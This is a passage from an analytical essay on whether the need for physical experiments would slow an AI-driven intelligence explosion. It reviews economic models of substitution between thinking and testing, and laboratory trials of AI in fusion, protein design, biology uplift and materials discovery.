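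Luuk says that the ceiling does not depend on how hard the task is. That is true if b, the chance that a scientist spots the best idea, stays the same, but for real scientists b surely falls as problems get harder. An ordinary chemist might have a b of 0.1 when she adjusts a familiar reaction and almost zero when she designs a molecular machine, so the ceiling would be much higher for the harder problem.

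A high ceiling still doesn't shorten the superintelligent agent's own wait. If b is close to 1, nearly every test succeeds, so choosing better what to test can't save much more time. In the simulation, the oracle was only 2 to 12 per cent faster than the agent with b = 0.9.

### What if tests can change?

An agent in Luuk's model can choose only which hypothesis to test. It can't shorten tests, combine them or replace them with a different experiment, though better reasoners have done all three. Luuk calls the fixed test time the strongest assumption in his model. He defends it by arguing that a new kind of test is itself a hypothesis, which takes time to check against the old test. He concedes that once a better instrument exists, later tests could be much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

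In the battery project, developing a faster test saves time only if the AI has enough tests to run. Suppose the AI thinks instantly and needs ten three-week tests. It first runs the old test three times, which takes nine weeks, to check that a three-day test gives the same answers. Its ten tests then take 30 days, so it finishes in a little over 13 weeks instead of 30. If it had needed only three tests, developing the quick one would have taken longer than using the slow one. With these numbers, the quick test saves time if the AI needs four or more. Faster tests would therefore help a takeoff that needs hundreds of similar tests much more than one that needs three.

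Each test in the model can also only succeed or fail. Luuk acknowledges that real experiments can reveal more, but argues that this would make little difference because the oracle already wastes almost no tests. That is a good argument about wasted tests, but it doesn't apply to successful ones, which make up nearly all of the oracle's 902 units. If one experiment could confirm three hypotheses at once, the oracle might need three experiments instead of nine.

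The oracle picks a productive hypothesis whenever one is available, so it could predict the result of nearly every test it runs. It still has to run each test because Luuk counts a hypothesis as knowledge only after an experiment has confirmed it. An engineer that sure of nine improvements would build one device with all nine and test it once, provided she could also foresee which new hypotheses each improvement would make available.

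A less certain engineer could try the same thing. If she has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each improvement, independently, she has about a 39 per cent chance of being right about all nine. That is a reasonable gamble if the tests are long and the devices are cheap, though she may not learn from a failure which improvement was wrong. Luuk calls the oracle unrealistically generous to the AI and says his model leaves out discovery by reasoning alone.

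### Testing in parallel

The simulation also leaves out parallel testing. In an appendix, Luuk repeats that some experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and adds that an agent needs money and permission to run many at once.

Both points are true, but the simulated times are too long for any agent with plenty of equipment. Suppose nine improvements form three separate chains, each with three steps that must be done in order. An agent that tests one hypothesis at a time needs at least nine test periods, while one with three laboratories working in parallel needs at least three. It might need more if interactions between the improvements force it to repeat some tests in combination.

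Parallel testing helps the less intelligent agent even more. If it can test every available hypothesis at once, it finishes at the same time as the oracle and only the cost differs, as when the two metallurgists had a furnace for every bar. Luuk similarly argues that if tests were cheap and fast, people could try many options and intelligence would be worth less. A more intelligent agent would then finish sooner only if it could shorten the tests or the chains.

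### Thinking and testing as substitutes

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. For a laboratory, the inputs might be thinking and tests. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of a test, a laboratory that wants the same progress at the lowest cost will run more tests per hour of thinking, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises.

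If σ is zero, the laboratory needs thinking and tests in a fixed proportion, like left and right shoes. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. A common formula for output, with T tests and an amount of thinking L, is

F = [gTˢ + (1 − g)Lˢ]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ,

and g is the weight on tests. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes T to the power g times L to the power 1 − g.) Suppose thinking and tests have equal weight, output starts at 1, and the number of tests doesn't change. More thinking then raises output as follows:

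| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but that ceiling might be 8 per cent above today's output or 512 times as high. So a proof that thinking and tests are complements wouldn't show that a takeoff has to be slow. When σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law, with g as the share of the work that AI can't speed up. Duraisamy's limit of 1.4 for aviation therefore depends on fairly strong complementarity as well as his guess of 30 per cent.

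*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the middle case, in which σ is 1. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of US spending on research and development. A million times as much thinking, with the same laboratories and equipment, would then give about 16,000 times as much research effort. But the 70 per cent figure describes how organisations divide their money now, and doesn't show whether σ is 1. With such a large increase in thinking, the gain in research effort depends far more on σ than on the weight.

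### What Whitfill and Wu estimated

Very few researchers have tried to measure σ for AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for AI research, where the experiments are computer runs. They asked whether AI that can completely replace human researchers could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips.

In their model, if σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a team of constant size would speed up without limit. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, since human researchers could then have caused the explosion by themselves. Their analysis concerns unlimited growth, though, and with σ at 0.9,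 growth could be large before the limit on research effort mattered.

They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then compared the computing used per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. As computing became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which suggests that computing and labour are good substitutes.

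But a larger model may need larger experiments. In an alternative version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. These experiments became more expensive even relative to wages, because the models grew faster than the price of computing fell. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

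So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. This is especially true of the second, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changes.

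Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and report similar results each time. That is true of the second version, where σ stayed close to zero or below it. But in the first version, one method of calculating computing prices gave a σ of 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite another estimate, that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. That would make the ratio of experiments to training nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. The two ratios may be based on different definitions of training, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about this split. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to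 publish what they spend on experiments, by field and over time.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also calls the evidence on computing mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and AI might learn to do it better. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far slow processes would hold back AI research. Training is probably the most important of these processes, and it can take three months or more for one model.

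Other models leave out limits on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, but it covers only whether AI can replace human thinking and excludes shortages of computing power for experiments. An intelligence explosion in that model therefore isn't evidence that experiments wouldn't slow a real one.

### Why the estimate doesn't transfer to engineering

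Whitfill and Wu's numbers apply to turbine blades only by analogy. A company that wants twice as many computer experiments can rent twice as many chips. The price of computing has fallen quickly for decades, but the price of keeping a metal bar hot for 1,000 hours has not. The formula also includes the number of tests a laboratory runs but not how long each one takes.

The disagreement over small experiments has a close parallel in engineering. A chemist can try a reaction cheaply in a flask, but the same reaction may overheat in an industrial tank, which has less surface for its volume and so loses heat more slowly. If she can predict the tank's behavior from the flask, some extra thinking replaces an expensive test; otherwise, she has to build something closer to full size. Whether thinking and testing are substitutes may therefore differ from one reaction to the next, and a single σ for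 all of engineering wouldn't mean much.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress can start fast and then stall. Suppose a job has two necessary steps that each take a day, and AI speeds up only one of them. Making that step ten times faster cuts the job from 48 hours to 26.4. Making it ten times faster again saves only about two more hours, and no further speedup of that step can bring the total below 24. They call this a growth spurt, and someone who saw only the first improvement might expect an explosion.

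### Feedback loops with a minimum length

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the time a test takes a more direct role. Economists often model self-improving AI by assuming that its capability A grows at a rate kAʳ. (This r is unrelated to Luuk's.) If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. People take this as a sign of extremely fast growth, though hardly anyone expects it to happen literally.

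Ord points out that such models treat improvement as continuous, whereas a real AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. He calls the time from one AI to its successor the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't reach infinity by that date, however large the improvements are. It could do so only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

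In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a model in which AIs speed up their own research. Suppose the AIs take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years, their speed would be infinite.

Now suppose that making and testing a new chip always takes at least three months. The doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. Growth is no longer infinite, but it is still fast. The computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, and 512 times as fast after five.

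Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. An AI can rewrite the software that manages its own work in seconds, but he expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months to bring benefits, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. With a minimum generation time, capability eventually grows linearly if each generation adds a fixed amount, or exponentially if each adds a fixed percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible. He expects growth to speed up while generations get shorter, continue at a steady high rate once they can't, and finally level off.

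Several things could make it level off. The AI might reach the limits of its hardware, its algorithms or the available energy, or lack training data on some subjects. It might also get stuck much earlier because of flaws in the original system. Ord also includes the need for experiments, since even a perfect reasoner would need them to learn new facts. But if an experiment can supply the missing fact, waiting for the result has the same effect as a longer generation time. It delays the AI without limiting it permanently.

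Ord warns that his result doesn't make self-improving AI safe or slow. An AI that did ten years of human research every year would be dangerous even if its progress never sped up further. His mathematics also doesn't determine how much each generation gains. If every generation had to wait for a 1,000-hour test, a year would have room for eight generations. After those eight, the AI would be about twice as capable if each generation were 10 per cent more capable than the one before, 256 times as capable if each were twice as capable, and 100 million times as capable if each were ten times as capable.

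## Laboratory trials of AI that designs or runs experiments

Luuk had to choose numbers for how well his agents pick experiments, but laboratory trials can measure this, at least for today's AI. To judge a trial, a reader needs to know how many physical samples the AI used, how many samples people would have needed without it, how long each cycle took, and who supplied the earlier data. An AI that finds a good alloy in 20 tests after studying the results of 100,000 earlier ones has relied on all of them, and it may need far more than 20 tests for a material that nobody has studied.

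### How software chooses the next experiment

Much of the software that chooses experiments uses Bayesian optimisation, which repeats three steps. First, a model predicts the result of each possible experiment and how far off that prediction is likely to be. Next, a rule called an acquisition function scores each experiment by how much the researcher stands to gain from it. The researcher then runs the highest-scoring experiment and adds the result to the data, which updates the model's predictions.

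Suppose the turbine engineer's best alloy so far has a strength of 100, and she can test one of three new recipes. One common rule scores each recipe by its expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat 100, counting any result below 100 as zero:

| Recipe | Predicted strength | Typical error | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 98 | 8 | 2.3 |
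| C | 96 | 8 | 1.6 |

The software picks B, although it predicts that B is weaker than A. Recipe A is almost certain to be slightly better than the present alloy, while B might be much better. If B turns out to be worse, the engineer can keep the alloy she has.

The test of B gives 93, five less than predicted. B and C contain nearly the same metals, so the model has probably overestimated C too. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the model's prediction for C falls by four, to 92, and the typical error of that prediction falls from 8 to 4.8. C's expected improvement drops to 0.1, so the software picks A next.

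If B had scored 108 instead, the prediction for C would have risen to 104, and the software would have picked C next. Because each choice depends on earlier results, the method needs fewer tests but has to run them one after another, at six weeks each for the turbine alloy. Many laboratories compromise by testing a batch of recipes in each round, which takes more tests but less time.

The saving also depends on the model correctly identifying which recipes are alike. If a trace of some element makes C much stronger than B, the software has dropped the best alloy on the list.

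### Shutting down a fusion plasma

Mehta (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications in Nuclear Fusion*, used this method on a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a very hot plasma. Tokamak experiments are scarce. Operators end each run, or "shot", by lowering the electric current in the plasma. Sometimes they lose the plasma suddenly, which is called a disruption. The more current the plasma is carrying when this happens, the more damage it can do. Physicists understand disruptions poorly and can't simulate them accurately, so Mehta needed real shots.

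The software chose nine numbers for each shutdown: when to start changing the current, the heating power and the plasma's shape, how fast to change each, and for how long. Mehta trained it on 1,173 usable shots that the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego had fired since 2004. The team then fired 41 new shots with 16 designs on eight days in 2022, and retrained the models as results came in.

In the 29 new shots with complete data, the plasma carried an average of 134,000 amperes when it disrupted. The average was 336,000 for about 11,000 other shots since 2015, and 389,000 for 25 shots from the same set of experiments. The current at disruption tended to fall as the trial went on, which suggests the software was learning from the new shots as well as the old ones. But the wider measure of damage that Mehta had set it to minimise showed no clear trend.

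The comparison isn't clean, because Mehta's team added its shutdowns to the ends of other scientists' experiments and couldn't control the state of the plasma when each shutdown began. Nobody ran a conventional search alongside the software's, either. The trial therefore suggests that 41 shots were enough for a large improvement, but it can't show how many shots the software saved.

The DIII-D tokamak can fire a shot every 10 to 15 minutes, so 41 shots in a row would take seven to ten hours. The campaign took most of a year because the team had to wait for suitable experiments by other people. Mehta reports that the laboratory plans its experiments years ahead and that some piece of hardware fails in essentially every one. An AI could have avoided the wait for other people's experiments if it had its own tokamak, but not merely by thinking faster than Mehta.

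### Designing proteins that bind

AI has saved many more tests in protein design, where researchers have far more data to learn from. Many modern drugs are antibodies, which work by sticking to a particular protein in the body, called the target. Companies usually find them by immunising animals or screening huge collections of candidates. Generative AI can instead design a protein to fit a chosen spot on the target, so a laboratory needs to make and test only the most promising designs.

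The largest claimed reduction in antibody screening comes from a company report, Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025). The company picked 52 targets for which the public database of protein structures contained no antibody. Its model, Chai-2, designed up to 20 antibody fragments of a given type for each target, and the company tested them in a single round. Of 701 designs, 109 bound to their target, a hit rate of 15.5 per cent, and 26 of the 52 targets had at least one design that bound. The company says earlier methods for designing antibodies from scratch rarely had hit rates above 0.1 per cent, so their users had to screen thousands to millions of designs.

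If every design has the same chance of working, a researcher needs 2,995 designs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one binder when the hit rate is 0.1 per cent, and 18 when it is 15.5 per cent. But chances in Chai Discovery's trial were not equal. The company tested an average of 13 or 14 designs per target. With a 15.5 per cent chance for each design, only about one target in ten would have ended up without a binder, but half of them did. The model evidently suits some targets much better than others, and a few more designs might not have helped with the difficult ones.

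The earlier hit rates also come from other groups working on other targets. Academic results support the same conclusion but are less dramatic. According to Asimov Press' *How to Design Antibodies*, the developers of BoltzGen, a free design program, tested it with several university laboratories and found reasonably strong binders in most cases, including for some targets unlike any with a known structure. *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch* (2025), from the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, describes a method that still needed large-scale screening and several rounds of laboratory evolution to improve the designs that worked.

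A larger trial has more reliable measurements, although the company that makes the AI ran it. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Anthropic had two versions of its AI model, Claude, design proteins that bind to 16 targets. Claude was given the targets' names, a computing budget and 16,000 words of instructions. It read about each target, chose where on the target's surface the proteins should bind, and installed and ran free design programs. After 24 to 48 hours it returned a ranked list of 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and measured the proteins without knowing which version of Claude had designed them or how it had ranked them.

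One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Across the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound, and 14 of those targets had at least one binder. Among the designs at the top of Claude's lists, 49 per cent bound. Testing only the top five on each list would still have found binders for 13 of the 14 targets.

One of the two laboratories, Adaptyv Bio, had already run open design competitions on six of these targets, so it had measured other people's designs with the same kind of test:

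| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude did clearly better on the first four targets, while the differences on EGFR and 15-PGDH are small enough to be due to chance. But Anthropic had put reports or results from four of the competitions on Claude's reading list, so it could learn from what the entrants had tried. The entrants also had different budgets, and some were beginners. Nobody compared Claude with an expert who had the same tools and money, so Shanehsazzadeh doesn't claim that Claude beat that standard.

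Most of the reduction in samples probably came from the specialised programs that predict how well a design fits its target. Claude's ranking picked out binders only about as well as the scores from those programs did. Claude mainly replaced the labour of the experts who choose the programs, run them and decide which designs to order. Replacing that labour matters too, because a company could then run a thousand such campaigns at once without hiring a thousand experts.

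The failures were hard to predict. None of Claude's 90 designs bound to MBP, a common bacterial protein, although other people's designs do bind to it. Only three of 90 bound to BBF-14, an artificial protein with no natural relatives. The programs had scored both sets of designs nearly as high as those for targets where Claude did well. Claude could narrow the choice to a few designs per target, but laboratory tests were needed to show which targets it had succeeded on.

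### What a hit leaves untested

A hit in these trials is a protein that sticks to its target in a dish. Chai Discovery counted a design as a hit if its binding signal was more than three times the background and exceeded it by a set amount. The company says it hadn't confirmed that the proteins stick to the intended spot, or measured whether they stay stable when warm, clump together, or make a solution too thick to inject. It had used software rather than experiments to estimate whether they might provoke an immune reaction. Anthropic's trial didn't test whether any protein that stuck to its target also changed what the target does, which is usually the purpose of a drug.

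A design needs to bind the right protein without also binding the wrong ones. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* project tested its designs against 127 targets and found designs that bound as intended for 115 of them. It also found unintended binding for all 127.

Some of these other properties are much harder to predict than binding. *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* describes a late-2025 contest in which 113 teams tried to predict five of them, including how well an antibody withstands heat and how readily it sticks to itself. The teams could train their models on 246 antibodies that had reached clinical trials, and the organisers scored them on 80 more whose results were kept secret. Different teams won on different properties, and the organisers called the models' performance limited. Predictions were generally worse for the 80 than for the 246, which suggests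 that the models had learned quirks of the training set. The organisers mainly asked for larger and more consistent sets of measurements. AI can't yet save many experiments on these properties because there is too little experimental data to train it well.

Designers can also test directly whether a protein does what they want. *Bits to Binders* was a competition to design part of a CAR-T cell, an immune cell that doctors alter to attack cancer. Teams submitted 12,000 small proteins meant to recognise CD20, a protein on the surface of some cancerous blood cells. The organisers put them into immune cells and looked for cells that multiplied when exposed to CD20. According to *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, 707 designs (about 6 per cent) passed.

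Individual teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent. All the teams designed for the same target and faced the same test, and the best team's designs worked 64 times as often as the worst team's. This comes close to directly measuring the skill that Luuk had to assume, and the range is much wider than his ceiling of 9. However, it compares the best of many human teams with the worst, and most teams were presumably well above the worst. The organisers also found patterns in the results that would have nearly doubled the success rate if the teams had known them beforehand. A second round could therefore start from better odds, but finding those patterns required testing 12,000 designs in the first.

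For binding alone, these trials support the optimists. Testing tens of designs can now find one that binds, where it used to take thousands or more, and one round of testing is often enough. Better thinking could then save little more time. Chai-2's designs took one day of computing and about two weeks in the laboratory, so an AI that designed them instantly would finish only a day sooner. If a drug needed four more rounds to fix its other properties, at two weeks each, it would be ready for animal tests after about ten weeks. Clinical trials would then still take years.

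### Novices at the bench

Claude could leave the laboratory work to professionals because anyone can pay a lab to measure whether two proteins stick together. For laboratory work that nobody sells as a service, an AI needs its own robots or people who will follow its instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience.

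In one trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to carry out a set of tasks modelled on a standard virology workflow. Each worked alone, without a teacher, in 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance.

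So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a large benefit, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In one task, growing cells in a dish, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

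Even so, the AI helped much less than the models' exam results would suggest. By then, the best models outscored experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. One reason for the gap was that the novices often couldn't get accurate answers to the more specialised questions. Another was probably their lack of manual skill. People in both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool. Over the eight weeks, the AI group's confidence in their models fell, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

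So in mid-2025 AI could give a beginner only some of the knowledge that laboratory work requires, and not the manual skill. AI companies have released much stronger models since, and this trial can't show how much those would help. It also provides little evidence about an AI that directs trained technicians, who already have the manual skill and mostly need to know which experiment to run.

### Laboratories that run themselves

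Robots could eliminate the need for skilled manual work. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of them. Ball (2024), in *Accelerating Materials Science with AI and Robotics*, argues that such laboratories suit simple, routine work, such as repeatedly changing the proportions of a mixture or the temperature of a furnace. They can run all night, test many samples at once and record their failures, which people seldom publish. Ball expects scientists to keep deciding what to investigate, and estimates that one or two pilot laboratories would cost $20 million to $40 million. The memo is a proposal and contains no trial results.

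The best-known trial so far, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows how hard it can be to count successes. Robots mixed powders, baked them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays, while software chose the recipes and interpreted the measurements. In November 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as novel. The lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37 per cent of them produced their target. Software trained on published recipes suggested the successful recipes for 35 of the 41 compounds, and software that learned from the lab's failures suggested the other six.

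In 2024 a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalyzed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The A-Lab team's predictions had assumed that each element sits at its own fixed positions in the crystal. The critics argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the elements had probably mixed at random over those positions, which gives compounds that chemists already knew. They also thought the software had fitted the X-ray measurements badly. The A-Lab team defended the work as a demonstration that a laboratory could make compounds without human help.

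Both sides can be right, since a robot may make the correct powder and the software may then misidentify it. But a wrong reading provides no information, so if the critics are right, the A-Lab's 355 runs produced far fewer than 355 useful results. A human chemist might have run only two or three experiments a day but noticed the problem in the first week.

A later trial had a result that was easier to measure. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced they had connected the GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's robots. The model chose mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells, and the robots tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds. The companies say this cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent from the best earlier result. People still handled the ingredients and improved the procedures.

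The trial was an impressive use of robots, but it used about 6,000 samples per round, so it is not evidence that AI needs few samples. Human chemists with the same robots and as many tests might have done as well. The trial does support the argument that cheap tests can run in parallel. That works for reactions that take hours and fit in a tiny well on a plastic plate, where testing thousands takes little more time than testing one, but it would work less well for turbine bars.

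### Counting the earlier experiments

Nearly all of these systems started from other people's experiments. The protein-design programs learned from structures that biologists had determined over decades, and the fusion software learned from 18 years of shots. A recent dispute shows how easily an announcement can leave out such work. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had already been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

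The argument is partly about credit, but it also affects estimates of how much experimental work the AI saved. Suppose a group has run 400 experiments over four years, and an AI reads the results and finds the answer after five more. The AI needed the first 400 experiments too, so its five should be compared with the number of further experiments the group would have needed by itself, not with the 400. If the group would have needed 200 more, the AI saved years of work, but if it would have needed only six, the AI saved one experiment.

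An AI that found something in the group's data that the group had missed would still be useful, as Swanson was when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. How many discoveries AI could make this way depends on how many remain unnoticed in laboratories' existing results, and none of these trials measured that.

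## The record in materials, vehicles and manufacturing

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of an AI that got new results from other people's experiments. Most of those experiments are in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that biologists set up in 1971. Each entry gives the measured positions of the atoms in a protein or another large biological molecule. The archive held 10,000 structures by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025, according to Berman and Burley's 2025 review, *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*. MacInChem's *PDB reaches a quarter of a million structures* gives the latest count as 250,741.

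These measurements were expensive. RCSB PDB, the archive's US data centre, estimates in *Economic Analysis* that replacing them would cost more than $20 billion, assuming an average of $100,000 per structure. Its *Enabling Breakthroughs in Scientific and Biomedical Research and Education* puts the cost at more than $23 billion. Both estimates are rough because they use one round number for experiments that range from routine to extremely difficult.

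In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report training AlphaFold for about 11 days on protein structures collected over 47 years and released by April 2018. They then entered it in a blind test on structures that the organisers had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best program. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in the training data, its typical error was 1.46 ångströms.

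*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of predicted structures for more than 214 million protein sequences. Measuring them all at $100,000 each would cost about $21 trillion. Nobody would have paid for that, and many of the predictions are less reliable than measurements, but the figure gives an idea of how much measurement predictions from stored samples can replace.

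AlphaFold also uses the protein sequences of living things as a second store of samples. If two parts of a protein touch, a change in one often goes with a matching change in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species shows which parts are close together. One collection used by Jumper and colleagues contained 2.2 billion sequences. AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. Jumper and colleagues also note that simulating the physics of folding had proved very hard even for moderate-sized proteins. Using stored data therefore solved a problem that computing alone had not.

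This case supports the fast-takeoff side, since 11 days of computing replaced an enormous amount of laboratory work. But the computing depended on thousands of biologists measuring the same kind of thing and storing the results in the same format, which most scientific journals eventually required. Laboratory work has not declined, either. Biologists submitted 17,063 structures in 2023 and, according to RCSB PDB, more than 20,000 in 2025.

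### Why materials are harder

A protein's sequence usually determines its shape under the conditions inside a cell, but a solid's composition alone doesn't determine its structure. Pure carbon, for example, can be diamond or graphite. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted together one part yttrium, one part cobalt and three parts silicon, and got a different crystal from the one predicted in a database. The calculated energies of the two crystals differed by only 0.008 electronvolts per atom. They add that some of the atoms' positions are disordered in about half the entries in the main catalogue of measured inorganic crystals.

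The range of sizes involved is another difficulty. Atoms are about a ten-billionth of a metre apart, while a crack in a turbine blade may be a centimetre long, a hundred million times that distance. The blade's strength can depend on what happens at every scale in between. Other properties involve fewer scales. The colour of an LED, for example, depends mostly on how electrons behave at the atomic scale.

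The order of the steps matters too. A copper wire ends up hard if a smith heats it and then hammers it cold, but soft if she hammers it first and then heats it. Even preparing a sample for measurement can change it. One of Di Gianluca's alloys, made of palladium, copper and germanium, gave one X-ray pattern on a cut face and a different one after grinding.

It is harder to say how well data transfer between laboratories. Some people in the field think sharing data is almost useless for certain problems, because vacuum chambers get dirty and instruments drift. That may be true of manufacturing recipes, but a carefully measured crystal structure is as useful to other laboratories as to the one that measured it. Published numbers need checking in any case. Latent.Space's *Why There Is No "AlphaFold for Materials"*, a newsletter's summary of an interview with the chemical engineer Heather Kulik,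 says her team found papers whose reported values didn't match their own graphs. Her group has still had a clear success with AI, designing a polymer that proved four times tougher when her collaborators made it.

### What became of GNoME's crystals

The largest attempt to avoid these difficulties through computation is GNoME, a DeepMind program that predicts new crystals. It counts a crystal as stable if no mixture of other known compounds, made from the same atoms, would have less energy. In 2023 DeepMind reported 381,000 new stable crystals. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) reports that the public file now lists 554,054, partly because DeepMind loosened the definition. About 60 per cent of the 381,000 came from swapping elements in crystals already on the list.

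The predictions rest on density functional theory, with the errors described earlier. DeepMind recalculated 139,541 of the crystals with a more elaborate functional, and Aduru found that 13 per cent of them were no longer stable. The share was 4 per cent for one group of metal alloys and 31 per cent for one group of oxides. This shows that the two methods disagree, but not which one is right. Stricter checks can remove far more. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) tested 894 materials that another project had reported as stable, and only 109 passed every test.

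Chemists have made few of the crystals that GNoME predicted. Google DeepMind (2023) said that outside laboratories had already made 736, or about 0.2 per cent of them. Those chemists were working independently, so their results support the predictions, but the predictions did not save them any experiments. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found 17 that chemists had made recently. Slides by Aykol (2024), a DeepMind researcher, describe new chlorides that another group made with the help of GNoME's predictions. GNoME has therefore contributed to new materials, contrary to what critics say, but there is no sign yet that any of them is used in a product.

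*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the crystals were at once new, credible and useful. DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all its claims.

Making a predicted compound can be quick. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports trying to make 16 in three days and succeeding with seven. At that pace, trying 381,000 crystals would take one laboratory 196 years, or a thousand laboratories ten weeks. It is harder to tell which compounds are new and what they are good for. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that Prein's group says six of its seven had been reported before. The A-Lab's builders have lowered their count to 36 successes out of 57 targets, and now say only that these were new to their prediction software.

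Di Gianluca's group tested 34 compounds that three other public databases list as stable or nearly so:

| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted crystal formed | 6 |
| The compound formed a different ordered crystal | 2 |
| Elements apparently mixed at random | 11 |
| The sample separated into several compounds | 11 |
| The team couldn't identify the product | 4 |

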